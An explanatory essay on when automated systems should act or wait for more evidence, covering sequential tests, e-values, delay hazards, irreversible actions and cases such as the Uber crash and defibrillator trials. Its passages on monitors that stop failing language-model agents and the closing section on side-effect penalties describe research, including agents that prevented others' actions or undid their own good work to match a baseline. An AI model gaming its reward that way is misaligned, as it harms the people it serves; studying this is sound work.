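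If designers can name the other possibilities, they can add them to the test. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a version by Lorden for several hypotheses, in which the system accepts a hypothesis once the evidence favours it over every other one by a set ratio. This version is only approximately optimal, but it gets closer to optimal as the error rates shrink. It would let the controller distinguish a runaway from a blocked pipe or a stuck sensor, but, like full validation, it does not help with a fault that nobody listed.

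### Thresholds that move and tests that stay valid

The error rates are also wrong if someone changes the bounds after seeing the data. Suppose an operator plans to wait for a lead of six but stops whenever the lead reaches four. The error rate is then 3.3%, the rate for a lead of four, but the operator still reports 0.6%. If the bounds change on a schedule fixed in advance, the designer can calculate the correct error rates beforehand.

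Repeating a fixed-length test after every new reading has much the same effect, because each time the result can cross the threshold by chance. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect in the monitoring of products built on language models. Companies often use a second language model, called a judge, to score a product's answers, and call in engineers when the scores fall. A common way to check the judge is to compare its scores with human ones, repeating a standard significance test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. Li found that this gave false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

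*Always-valid tests* keep the false-alarm rate within a set limit, however often someone checks the data and whenever they stop. Many of these tests use *e-values*. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The game is fair if the claim is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 units. A controller that acts only when the e-value reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, even if it never stops watching. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general form of this limit in 1939.

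The running ratio in Wald's test is one example of such winnings. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the resulting always-valid test is Wald's test without the lower bound. With the 70% sensor, the controller acts once alarms outnumber quiet readings by six, which takes about 15 readings on average if the runaway is present from the start. Without a lower bound, the controller can't stop and declare the reactor normal. If the runaway begins late, this simple version is also slow to act, because alarms must first make up the long lead of quiet readings that Page's test removes. Other versions can lose less by betting small amounts while the readings look normal.

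Li built a monitor of this kind that also checks whether a fall in the scores comes from a worse product or from a judge that its supplier has updated without notice. Because a single test cannot distinguish these causes, the monitor regularly gives the judge a fixed set of old answers that people have already scored. A change in the product cannot affect those answers, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge has changed. If this test and the main one both raise an alarm within a set interval, the monitor attributes the fall to the judge.

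In 60 runs with a real change of judge model, the monitor identified the judge as the cause every time. When Li instead gave the judge stricter scoring instructions, which also disturbed the main test, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 runs. The test on the old answers needs only bounded scores and a known starting average, so it doesn't require specifying every probability in advance. However, the human-scored answers must exist before monitoring begins, and the monitor recognises only the two causes it was built for. A reactor could use the same idea if its sensor regularly measured an object at a known temperature.

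*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies e-values to language-model agents. A separate model, the verifier, scores each step of an agent's work, and a monitor uses the scores to try to stop runs that will end in a wrong answer. A false alarm is a stopped run that would have succeeded. The monitor multiplies up the evidence much as Wald's test does, but the true likelihood ratios of a verifier's scores are unknown, so the researchers estimated them from past runs. Because Ville's limit is not guaranteed to hold for estimated ratios, they took a set of successful past runs, recorded the highest ratio each reached, and set the threshold so that few of them would have crossed it.

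On the HotpotQA question set, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, a threshold based on a variant of Ville's limit caught 84% of failing runs but also stopped 41% of successful ones, just over the permitted rate. The threshold based on past runs caught 78% and stopped 31%. These false-alarm rates would be far too high for a reactor but may be acceptable when a false alarm only means restarting a task. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early saved 16% of the text the model would have generated but lost 14% of its correct answers. The other methods saved less than 2% with a similar loss.

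A simpler monitor may do almost as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of E-valuator with a single fixed threshold on the latest score, also set from past runs. On mathematics problems, the fixed threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, much earlier than E-valuator, but E-valuator caught more of them. The version of E-valuator that relied on Ville's limit exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate for one of the two models when that rate was 5% or 10%.

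Sadhuka and colleagues had instead found that E-valuator stopped failing runs sooner than a fixed threshold did. The two groups used different models and verifiers, and measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues measured speed only on the failures that a monitor caught, which favours a monitor that catches the obvious ones early and misses the rest. Their results therefore do not establish that the fixed threshold is faster over all failures.

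The quality of the scores made a larger difference. With a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors that used scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90% of wrong solutions. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced those scores with the probabilities that the solving model had assigned to its own words, which require almost no extra computation, the monitors caught only about half.

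## When waiting raises the risk

The calculations so far have applied the same penalty to every reading, although a minute's delay does most of its harm when the runaway is real. The *delay hazard*, h, accounts for this. It is the probability that a real danger causes its damage during one more period of waiting, which is one minute for the reactor.

### What one more minute costs

After the first alarm, the probability of a runaway is 9%. Shutting down at once has an expected cost of 0.91 of a batch, because 91% of such shutdowns ruin a healthy one. Suppose the controller can instead wait a minute for a second reading, then shut down if it is an alarm and run on if it is quiet. The expected cost of waiting has three parts:

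- The vessel may burst during the minute, which adds 0.09 × h × 19, or about 1.71h.
- The second reading may miss a runaway that has not yet done its damage, which adds 0.09 × (1 − h) × 0.01 × 19, or about 0.02 × (1 − h).
- The second reading may be another false alarm, which adds 0.91 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01.

Together they come to:

cost of waiting = 0.03 + 1.70h

Waiting is better than shutting down until h exceeds about 52%. One alarm is enough to decide when the system has to choose immediately, but it doesn't justify an immediate shutdown if the danger develops slowly.

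The same calculation gives the probability of a runaway above which the controller should not wait for one more reading.

| Delay hazard per minute | Cost of waiting after one alarm (in batches) | Probability above which to shut down at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 84% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 72% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 32% |
| 30% | 0.54 | 15% |
| 52% | 0.91 | 9% |
| 80% | 1.38 | 6% |
| 100% | 1.72 | 5% |

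If waiting adds no risk, the limit is 84%, the test-treatment threshold for a free reading. If a real runaway is certain to burst the vessel within the minute, waiting is no better than continuing to run, and the limit falls to 5%, the threshold for a forced choice.

With a hazard of 10%, shutting down at every first alarm ruins 9,990 healthy batches in a million checks. Waiting for a second alarm ruins only about 100, but 99 vessels burst during the extra minute and the second reading misses about 9 more runaways. If each runaway counts as 19 lost batches, those 108 are equivalent to 2,052 batches, so waiting still loses far less in total.

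Anyone who thinks 108 burst vessels are too many for the sake of 9,890 batches is disagreeing with the assumption that a miss is as bad as losing 19 batches. If a miss is as bad as losing 100 batches, waiting is worthwhile only when h is below 9%. If it is as bad as losing 500, h must be below 1%.

A second alarm leaves much less reason to wait. The probability of a runaway is then 91%, so the expected loss from shutting down is only 0.09 of a batch, while the expected loss from a minute's delay is about 17h. Even a conclusive third reading would be worth waiting for only if h were below about 0.5%.

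Designers will rarely know h exactly, but for a single wait they need only its average, because the expected harm rises in proportion to h. If hazards of 10% and 90% are equally likely, the controller should decide as if h were 50%. Over several minutes the uncertainty matters more, because each minute without a burst is evidence. If h is 50%, half of real runaways would burst the vessel within a minute, so a minute without a burst halves the odds that a runaway is under way.

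### Why the threshold falls as a deadline nears

The delay hazard rises as a runaway speeds up. If the hazard rose from 1% to 10% to 30% over three minutes, the threshold for immediate shutdown would fall from 72% to 32% to 15%. The controller should accept weaker evidence later because it gains less from another reading.

Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, a decision-maker takes readings to choose between two hypotheses before a deadline. The decision-maker knows how likely each possible deadline is, but not which one will occur. The penalty is 1 for a wrong choice, a small amount c for each reading, and d for missing the deadline.

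The best policy is to keep observing while the probability of one hypothesis stays between two thresholds. These thresholds never move apart, and they eventually meet if a deadline is certain to come. At that point the decision-maker should choose the more likely hypothesis.

The proof compares the loss from stopping now with the loss from taking another reading. Another reading can be worth taking only if the probability is in a middle range, because it is a waste when the probability is already close to 0 or 1. Postponing the whole process by one step adds at least c to the loss, and usually more because the deadline is nearer, so this range cannot widen over time.

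The result depends on two conditions. First, missing the deadline must be at least as bad as guessing, or the decision-maker may prefer to let the time run out. Second, the risk that the deadline comes soon must never decrease as time passes. If the risk is the same in every period, the situation looks identical after each reading, so the thresholds stay level. A danger likely to strike either early or much later breaks the second condition, because the risk drops once the early period has passed safely. It may then be right to demand stronger evidence again.

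Frazier and Yu also assume a deadline that arrives whichever hypothesis is true, but a healthy reactor has no deadline. Their theorem therefore does not exactly apply to the reactor, although a rising hazard lowers its shutdown threshold for the same reason.

In the simulations, readings came out positive 45% of the time under one hypothesis and 55% under the other. The decision thresholds fell earlier when the deadline was less certain, even though its average time stayed the same. They also fell earlier when the penalty for missing the deadline, d, was larger, but this shift grew slowly, roughly with the logarithm of d. A controller whose designers have only a vague idea of when a runaway becomes unstoppable should therefore act sooner than one whose designers have a precise estimate.

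When a deadline is known exactly and waiting until then does no harm, there is little reason to act early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) analyses tests in which all detections by a fixed deadline count equally and later ones don't count, under a cap on false alarms. When the test looks for a shift in the average of normally distributed readings, the best version never acts before the deadline, because later readings could still reverse the result. With yes-or-no readings, it can sometimes act sooner. For example, a test that requires eight alarms out of ten can act as soon as the eighth arrives. For the reactor, the deadline is the last moment when a shutdown still works, which comes before the vessel bursts.

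People and animals also seem to behave as if the penalty for waiting grows over time. *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making* (Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues, 2012) used data from two monkeys and six people who watched moving dots and judged, whenever they were ready, whether the dots were drifting left or right. From the subjects' accuracy at each moment, the researchers inferred the penalty per second that would make their timing optimal. The inferred penalty was steady for a short time and then rose rapidly. Neither a constant penalty nor no penalty could explain the behaviour.

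That inference assumes that the subjects were trying to maximize reward per unit of time, although the people's pay did not depend on how well they did. Falling thresholds can also have another cause. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, showed that the best threshold can change over time because the decision-maker does not know how hard the task is, even without a deadline or a penalty for observing. If many readings have failed to settle a question, they are probably not very informative, so further ones are worth less. A controller whose sensor has produced half alarms and half quiet readings for twenty minutes is in this position even if the hazard has not changed.

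### When acting also loses its value

Delay can also reduce what an action achieves. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013; first presented in 1991) describes Protos, a program that recommended emergency treatment. Protos had all its observations at the start, but it needed time to calculate the probability of each illness. After each step of the calculation, it estimated whether a more precise answer would be worth the harm done by further delay.

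Horvitz and Rutledge expressed that harm in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. They asked a decision-maker to compare being treated at a given time with a lottery between instant recovery and instant death. The chance of death at which the decision-maker found the two equally good measured how bad treatment at that time would be. Repeating the question for later times showed how much harm delay added.

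In one test, a patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart, caused either by heart failure or by loss of fluid. Treating heart failure means removing fluid, while treating fluid loss means adding it, and the wrong choice can kill the patient. Protos calculated for 115 seconds before recommending treatment for heart failure. It had by then proved that further calculation could not change the recommendation, which is close to full validation.

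The researchers then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made Protos treat delay as more harmful. The rate at which the value of treating heart failure decayed rose from 0.001 to 0.008 per second. Protos gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before it had a proof. At the higher rate, treatment would have kept 79% of its value after 30 seconds but 40% after 115.

As a treatment loses value, however, the probability needed to justify it rises. If a shutdown after several minutes can prevent only half as much damage, the reactor's M falls from 19 to 9.5, and the threshold for a forced choice rises from 5% to 9.5%. A single alarm, which puts the probability at 9%, would no longer justify ruining a batch.

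Time pressure can lower or raise the amount of evidence a controller needs before it acts. While a shutdown still works, the prospect that it will soon stop working is a reason to act on less evidence. Once a shutdown has lost much of its value, the controller needs more evidence to justify the same disruption. If the controller waits too long, doing nothing may become the correct choice, even though it would have been wrong earlier.

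Protos looked only one step ahead, so it sometimes delayed too long. Horvitz and Rutledge found cases where another moment of calculation appeared worthwhile several times in a row while the patient's prospects steadily worsened. In some cases a faster loss of value even made Protos calculate for longer, because the threshold moved with its estimate and stayed close to it. In response, Horvitz and Rutledge experimented with versions that looked two or more steps ahead.

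### The one-second pause in the Uber test car

The Uber crash in Tempe shows what happens when designers choose a fixed waiting time without regard to the delay hazard. The software suppressed emergency braking for one second to guard against false alarms. According to the NTSB report, this pause applied only when avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than the software's limits allowed. If the software recognised a danger early enough to brake within those limits, it did so without a pause.

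The pause therefore began only when the braking the car was permitted to use could no longer prevent a collision unless the situation changed. A second's delay would have done much less harm when the pedestrian was still far away. Uber had placed its protection against false alarms at the moment when delay was most dangerous, which is the opposite of using an evidence threshold that falls as the deadline approaches.

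Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second pause began and less than 4 metres away when it ended. Local police calculated that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, whereas the software's limit was 0.71 g. At 0.92 g, stopping from 43 miles per hour takes about 21 metres, plus the distance the car covers while the brakes build up force. Immediate full braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact far slower.

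Uber's software was not allowed to brake that hard. It was also not allowed to brake hard just to soften a collision, in effect as if a less severe impact had no value. The NTSB found that this feature increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when that can only make a crash less severe.

A shorter pause would not have fixed the earlier failures. The system did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and 2.5 seconds before impact it still predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds it detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it. It did not determine that this was no longer possible until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing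 them.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against over-reliance on automation as contributing causes. It also listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient state oversight of testing. The crash is good evidence of how the pause worked, but it cannot show how many deaths such a pause causes or how many dangerous false alarms it prevents.

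### Earthquake warnings

Earthquake early warning systems detect the first waves near an earthquake's source and send alerts to people farther away before the strong shaking reaches them. Waiting improves the estimate of how strong the shaking will be but shortens the warning. Suppose strong shaking will reach a town 30 seconds after an earthquake begins. An alert sent after 8 seconds gives people 22 seconds to take cover, while one sent after 20 seconds gives them only 10.

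A large earthquake takes time to grow, so even a perfect system can't always determine at the start that the shaking will be destructive. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning would be possible if the only delays were the time an earthquake takes to develop and the time its strong shaking takes to arrive. In their calculations, users alerted at a low level of expected shaking got longer warnings on average, while those alerted only for severe shaking were less likely to get a warning in time to use it.

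The disadvantage of a low level is that many alerts are for earthquakes that do no damage. Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues (2019) examined this trade-off in *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy*. The Columbian, a newspaper, reported that they simulated tens of millions of hypothetical earthquakes in California. Minson and colleagues found that shaking varies so much from place to place that correct alerts would not be the most common outcome even if the system knew an earthquake's size and location accurately. Missed alerts were more common than false ones. For users who can tolerate false alerts, the best strategy was to request warnings starting at an expected level of shaking far below what causes damage.

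According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, a system with an excellent chance of catching the sort of earthquake that happens twice in a decade would probably also give four false warnings in that time. If it gives two useful warnings and four false ones, responding to all six is worthwhile when a useful warning prevents more than twice the harm that a false one causes. This is easily true for someone who only has to get under a table. Slowing a train for each alert is more disruptive, but it can prevent a deadly derailment. For a factory that needs a day to restart, a higher alert threshold might be better.

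These studies concern false alerts about real earthquakes, but on 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People almost 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, and the agency cancelled it several minutes later (Fang, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, 2025). The USGS said this was probably the first time it had issued a completely bogus earthquake report (Reuters, *Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, 2025).

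USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced the false alert to five seismometers. Three produced false readings because of a fault in communications with the data centres. A fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local city noise. Agreement among five stations would be strong evidence if their errors were independent, but three of these errors had the same cause.

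A higher alert threshold would not necessarily have stopped this alert, since the software calculated that a strong earthquake was under way. Waiting for more independent confirmation might have stopped it, but would also delay real alerts, most seriously for people close to the source. In January 2026, USGS said its safeguards had been insufficient and it was working on changes, including to how the software recognises false triggers. It intended to keep requiring extremely rapid detection and did not say any change was complete.

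### Defibrillators that wait longer

The studies of earthquake alerts favour acting early, but clinical trials of implanted defibrillators favour waiting. These devices monitor the heart and respond to a dangerously fast rhythm with rapid pacing or an electric shock. They can also treat a fast but less dangerous rhythm, a response doctors call inappropriate therapy. Waiting lets the device use more heartbeats to identify the rhythm and gives the rhythm time to stop on its own. But if the heart is no longer pumping blood, each second of delay increases the danger.

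In 2012, Moss and colleagues reported MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients who were at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had not yet had one. They randomly assigned each patient's implanted defibrillator to one of three settings.

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Wait, conventional setting | Wait, delayed setting | Wait, high-rate setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | 60 seconds | No treatment |
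| 200–249 | 1 second | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of patients with the conventional setting received inappropriate therapy, compared with 5% with the delayed setting and 4% with the high-rate setting. The death rate was 44% lower with the delayed setting than with the conventional one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. It was 55% lower with the high-rate setting, which was significant, but that setting mainly tested a higher heart-rate threshold, so it provides less evidence about the effect of waiting.

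Appropriate therapy, meaning treatment of a fast rhythm that came from the heart's lower chambers, also fell, from 22% of patients with the conventional setting to 6% with the delayed one. Because patients were randomly assigned, the groups are unlikely to have differed this much in how often such rhythms began, so many of the rhythms must have ended by themselves during the wait. The conventional devices had identified these rhythms correctly but treated patients who did not need it.

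ADVANCE III, which Gasparini and colleagues reported in 2013, tested a smaller delay in 1,902 patients. The standard devices responded once 18 of the last 24 heartbeats were fast, and the others once 30 of the last 40 were. At about 190 beats per minute, the longer setting meant waiting roughly 10 seconds instead of 6. The longer wait cut treatments from 67 to 42 per 100 patient-years and reduced the rate of inappropriate shocks by 45%.

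Deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups, at 5.5 and 6.3 per 100 patient-years. Fainting caused by abnormal rhythms was more common with the longer wait, at 3.1 cases per 100 patient-years compared with 1.9. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. Together, the two trials give strong evidence that longer waits prevent needless treatment and weaker evidence that they save lives.

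### How fast the danger grows and how often it passes

The reactor calculation has to change if a real danger can pass without any action. Let s be the probability that this happens during one period of waiting. Suppose the system is already certain that the danger is real, and that acting later works as well as acting now. Waiting is then better when:

s × F > h × M

The left side is what waiting saves when the action turns out to be unnecessary, and the right side is the extra damage caused by delay. For the reactor, M is 19 times F, so waiting for a confirmed runaway to stop by itself would make sense only if it were more than 19 times as likely to stop in the next minute as to burst the vessel. For a defibrillator, M is far larger than F, because M is a death and F is a needless treatment. Waiting can still be right at moderate heart rates, where a rhythm often ends by itself and seldom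 kills within a minute. Waiting is much more dangerous at very high rates, where even the delayed setting in MADIT-RIT allowed only 2.5 seconds.

The Uber software was in nearly the opposite situation. With a pedestrian 22 metres ahead of a car travelling at 43 miles per hour, the danger was unlikely to pass within a second, and waiting that long used up almost all the distance left for braking. Guarding against false alarms was reasonable, since needless hard braking can also cause a crash. But a pause could do that with less danger to the pedestrian only if it came earlier, while the car still had room to stop.

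Earthquake warnings differ from defibrillators mainly in how much harm a needless action does. Many earthquakes that trigger an early alert never become destructive where the user is, so in that sense the danger often passes. Waiting is still a poor choice for someone who can take cover with little harm or effort, because they lose time they need if the shaking turns out to be severe. The speed of the danger and its chance of passing explain much of the difference between the cases, but a system has to weigh them against F and M.

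The evidence for the three cases is also unequal. Only the defibrillator trials compared waiting times directly in large randomised groups. The earthquake results come from models, and the crash is one event with several causes. None of the three cases gives a waiting time that designers could apply to another system. Delays added by human confirmation or imposed by an opponent raise further difficulties, which later sections cover.

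The delayed setting in MADIT-RIT suggests a practical way to handle a hazard that changes. The device used heart rate as a rough guide to urgency and waited 60, 12 or 2.5 seconds accordingly, without having to estimate the probability of death. A reactor controller could use how fast the temperature is rising in the same way. After one alarm, it should take another reading if a slow rise meant a delay hazard of 10% a minute, but shut down at once if a fast rise meant 80%.

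## Irreversible actions taken on partial information

So far, a needless shutdown of the reactor has wasted one batch, and the plant could then start another. But some shutdowns do lasting damage. For example, if the contents solidify once heating and stirring stop, the owner may have to scrap the vessel. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. Evidence that arrives after such an action can't help with that decision, because the controller can no longer respond to it.

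### Why learning favours the choice that stays open

Economists first analysed this problem for land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness area when development is permanent and people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth. It shows that a planner who treats the average outcome as if it were certain overvalues development, because only preserving the land allows a second decision with better information. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

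Suppose a dam is worth 10 if built now and 9 if built next year. The valley without a dam is worth either 2 or 16, with equal probability, and a survey will show which within the year. A planner who treats the average of 9 as certain will build now. But waiting is worth 12.5 on average, because the planner can build for 9 if the valley turns out to be worth 2, and preserve it if it turns out to be worth 16. If a year's delay still lowers the dam's value by 1, building now is better only when the dam is worth more than 15. This holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, because the comparison uses only averages.

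*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD uses Arrow and Fisher's narrower term, quasi-option value, for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, waiting is worth 12.5 with a survey and would be worth 9 without one, so the quasi-option value is 3.5.

### A shutdown that ruins the reactor

Suppose a needless shutdown ruins the reactor, a loss equal to 9 batches, so F = 9, while the loss from a miss, M, stays at 19. The action threshold for a forced choice rises from 5% to 9 / (9 + 19), or 32%. After one alarm, the probability of a runaway is only 9%, so one alarm no longer justifies a shutdown.

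The controller can also wait a minute for a second reading and shut down only if that is an alarm too. With a delay hazard of 10%, the expected costs after one alarm are:

| Choice | Expected cost (in batches) |
|---|---|
| Shut down now | 8.19 |
| Never shut down | 1.71 |
| Wait a minute, then follow the second reading | 0.27 |

Waiting still carries an expected loss of 0.17 batches from the vessel bursting during the minute, but the expected loss from a second false alarm rises from 0.01 to 0.08 batches. If the controller had to decide now, its best choice would be never to shut down, with an expected loss of 1.71 batches. The option to wait is therefore worth about 1.44 batches.

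If a shutdown would be ruinous, the controller should also require a higher probability before it stops taking readings and acts. The table compares this threshold with the one for a shutdown that loses only a batch.

| Delay hazard per minute | Shut down at once above this probability, F = 1 | The same, F = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 72% | 96% |
| 10% | 32% | 81% |
| 30% | 15% | 60% |
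| 80% | 6% | 37% |
| 100% | 5% | 32% |

Two alarms in a row make a runaway about 90% likely, which justifies deliberately ruining the reactor if the hazard is 10% a minute. If the hazard is 1% a minute, the controller should wait for a third reading.

Economists have a second measure of option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how it relates to the earlier measure. According to Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, the quasi-option value measures the value of learning if the decision-maker waits, while the Dixit–Pindyck value measures the net benefit of waiting.

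Both are 1.44 for the ruinous shutdown, but they differ for the original shutdown, which loses one batch. If the controller waits a minute but learns nothing, its best choice is still to shut down, with a total loss of 1.08. A second reading reduces this to 0.20, so learning is worth about 0.89. Shutting down immediately loses 0.91, so waiting saves only 0.71. The difference is the 0.17 lost to the delay. A designer who counts the full value of learning but ignores the delay will make the controller wait too long.

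### When doing nothing is irreversible too

Acting and waiting can both have irreversible consequences. In 2000 Pindyck described two opposed irreversibilities in environmental policy. A policy to reduce pollution may commit a society to spending that it can't recover, which is a reason to wait for better information. But pollution may also accumulate and do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. Neither consideration always outweighs the other. The OECD gives a related example of fishing boats, which are hard to convert to other uses, so money spent on them can be as irrecoverable as a lost natural resource.

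For the reactor, the delay hazard measures how quickly inaction becomes irreversible. When a shutdown is ruinous, the option to wait after one alarm is worth 1.61 batches with no hazard, 0.77 with a hazard of 50%, and nothing with a hazard of about 95%. When a shutdown is almost harmless, the controller should shut down first and investigate afterward, because shutting down keeps the choice open. For example, if a restart meant losing only a tenth of a batch and the hazard were 10%, shutting down at once would lose 0.09 batches on average, and waiting would lose 0.19.

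Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich studied a similar conflict in the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. People who expect better science soon may put off costly measures until they know whether they need them, or they may limit the damage now so that they still have a choice later. In Gollier and Treich's analysis, expecting to learn more can favour either more or less prevention today, depending partly on people's attitude to risk.

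In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a general test of whether the prospect of learning more favours restraint or commitment. For a yes-or-no decision, the test uses a plot of the later value of having committed, minus the later value of having held back, against the probability that the decision-maker will eventually assign to the danger. More learning spreads these probabilities out. If the curve bends downward, the spread lowers the average benefit of committing, so more learning favours restraint, and if it bends upward, more learning favours commitment. If the curve bends both ways, the test gives no general answer.

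The dam's curve bends downward because a planner can use the survey only if they have not yet built. An emergency cooling system's curve bends upward. Suppose installing the system costs 1, which the owner can't recover, and using it costs 4. There is a 30% chance of a danger, in which case using the system prevents damage of 10. Without a sensor, the owner would spend 4 to prevent an average of 3, so they would never use the system and should not install it. With a perfect sensor, they would use it only when necessary and gain 1.8 on average, which more than covers the installation. Expecting to learn more therefore justifies an irreversible expense, because the owner needs the system to respond to what the sensor shows.

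Many decisions also allow partial action. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value need to change when a planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it.

### Better information and fewer options

Waiting often closes some options. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem a *maturing Markov decision process* in *When to Commit and When to Defer*. A Markov decision process is a standard model of a series of decisions, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In the maturing version, each new stage brings better information and permanently removes at least one option.

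The analysis concerns actions that will still be available at the next stage. It compares three plans:

- Take the best of these actions now.
- Choose one now, but carry it out at the next stage.
- Wait for the new information, then choose.

The information gain is the value of choosing after the information arrives minus the value of choosing before, with the action taken at the next stage in both cases. For actions that will still be available at that stage, the cost of delay is an upper bound on what the system loses by waiting until then. If the information gain is at least as large as the cost of delay, the system can postpone all of these actions without loss and only has to decide whether to use an option that is about to expire.

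The reactor fits this model loosely, since none of its options expires on a fixed date, but the comparison still works. After one alarm, with a ruinous shutdown and a hazard of 10%, the information gain of 1.44 exceeds the loss from delay of 0.17, so the controller should wait. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it fails once the hazard exceeds about 47%, although waiting remains the best choice up to about 95%. When the condition fails, Liu and colleagues compare each lasting action separately with the best expiring one.

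They tested the idea in a simulated warehouse that orders stock every week. The cheaper of two suppliers accepts orders only on Monday. The other charges 1.5 times as much but accepts orders until Thursday, when a better demand forecast is available. Both deliver the following Monday, so at first waiting until Thursday to place the expensive orders has no disadvantage. They trained one program that could order from either supplier on Monday and another that had to leave the expensive orders until Thursday. The program that had to wait earned 2,514 on average, compared with 2,382 for the other.

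Liu and colleagues then reduced the cheap supplier's capacity and added a surcharge to each late order. The table shows how much more the program that always deferred earned over a whole run, and how much better always deferring would be in the final week if both programs made the best choices available.

| Surcharge per late unit | Advantage of always deferring, trained programs | Advantage with the best possible choices, final week only |
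|---|---|---|
| 0 | +43 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +179 | 0 |
| 1 | +210 | −2.6 |
| 2 | +52 | −10.8 |
| 2.5 | −20 | −16.6 |
| 3 | −91 | −22.6 |

The two columns cover different periods, so only their signs can be compared. If every choice is optimal, banning early orders can't help, and at a surcharge of 1 it already does some harm. The trained program still gained from the ban at this surcharge, probably because it had fewer actions to learn about in a limited number of trials. The reversal at higher surcharges supports the theory, but the large advantage at a surcharge of 1 comes mostly from simpler training.

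Another version dropped the early orders that a calculation ruled out. In a separate test on the final week, with no surcharge, this version did slightly worse than always deferring, but it did clearly better at surcharges of 1 and above. Designers who know roughly what delay costs can therefore do better than always deferring.

In another test, a program searched a maze for treasure. It could end a stage to get the next clue to the treasure's location, but a rockfall would then permanently close some rooms. In the larger maze, programs with no restriction on ending a stage ended the first one early in 70% of runs, often giving up rooms they could still have searched. Programs that had to deal with the rooms about to close first ended it early in 9% of runs and scored higher.

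### Penalties for closing off options

These calculations assume that designers know how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. A *reinforcement learning* system instead tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. It can't learn from a mistake that destroys it or its surroundings, and its reward may not account for everything that matters. Some researchers have therefore tried to give such systems a general incentive to avoid irreversible changes.

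Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

Here β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, a robot will walk around a vase rather than break it, but will still break eggs when asked for an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would prevent it from making the omelette.

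A simple way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. This gives any irreversible change the maximum penalty, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. *Relative reachability* measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state, on average. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. With the simple measure, it took the shortest route and pushed the box irretrievably into a corner. The agent took a longer route when relative reachability was used, and left the box where it could still be moved.

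The choice of baseline also affects how the agent behaves. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In a simulated restaurant, one such agent took a sushi dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent.

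Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. But it misses delayed effects, such as those of placing a vase on a moving belt, unless the agent also simulates what happens next.

Even the improved baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no damage. The same problem would arise in a runaway reactor that will explode if the controller does nothing. The penalty would not discourage the controller from wrecking equipment that the explosion would have destroyed.

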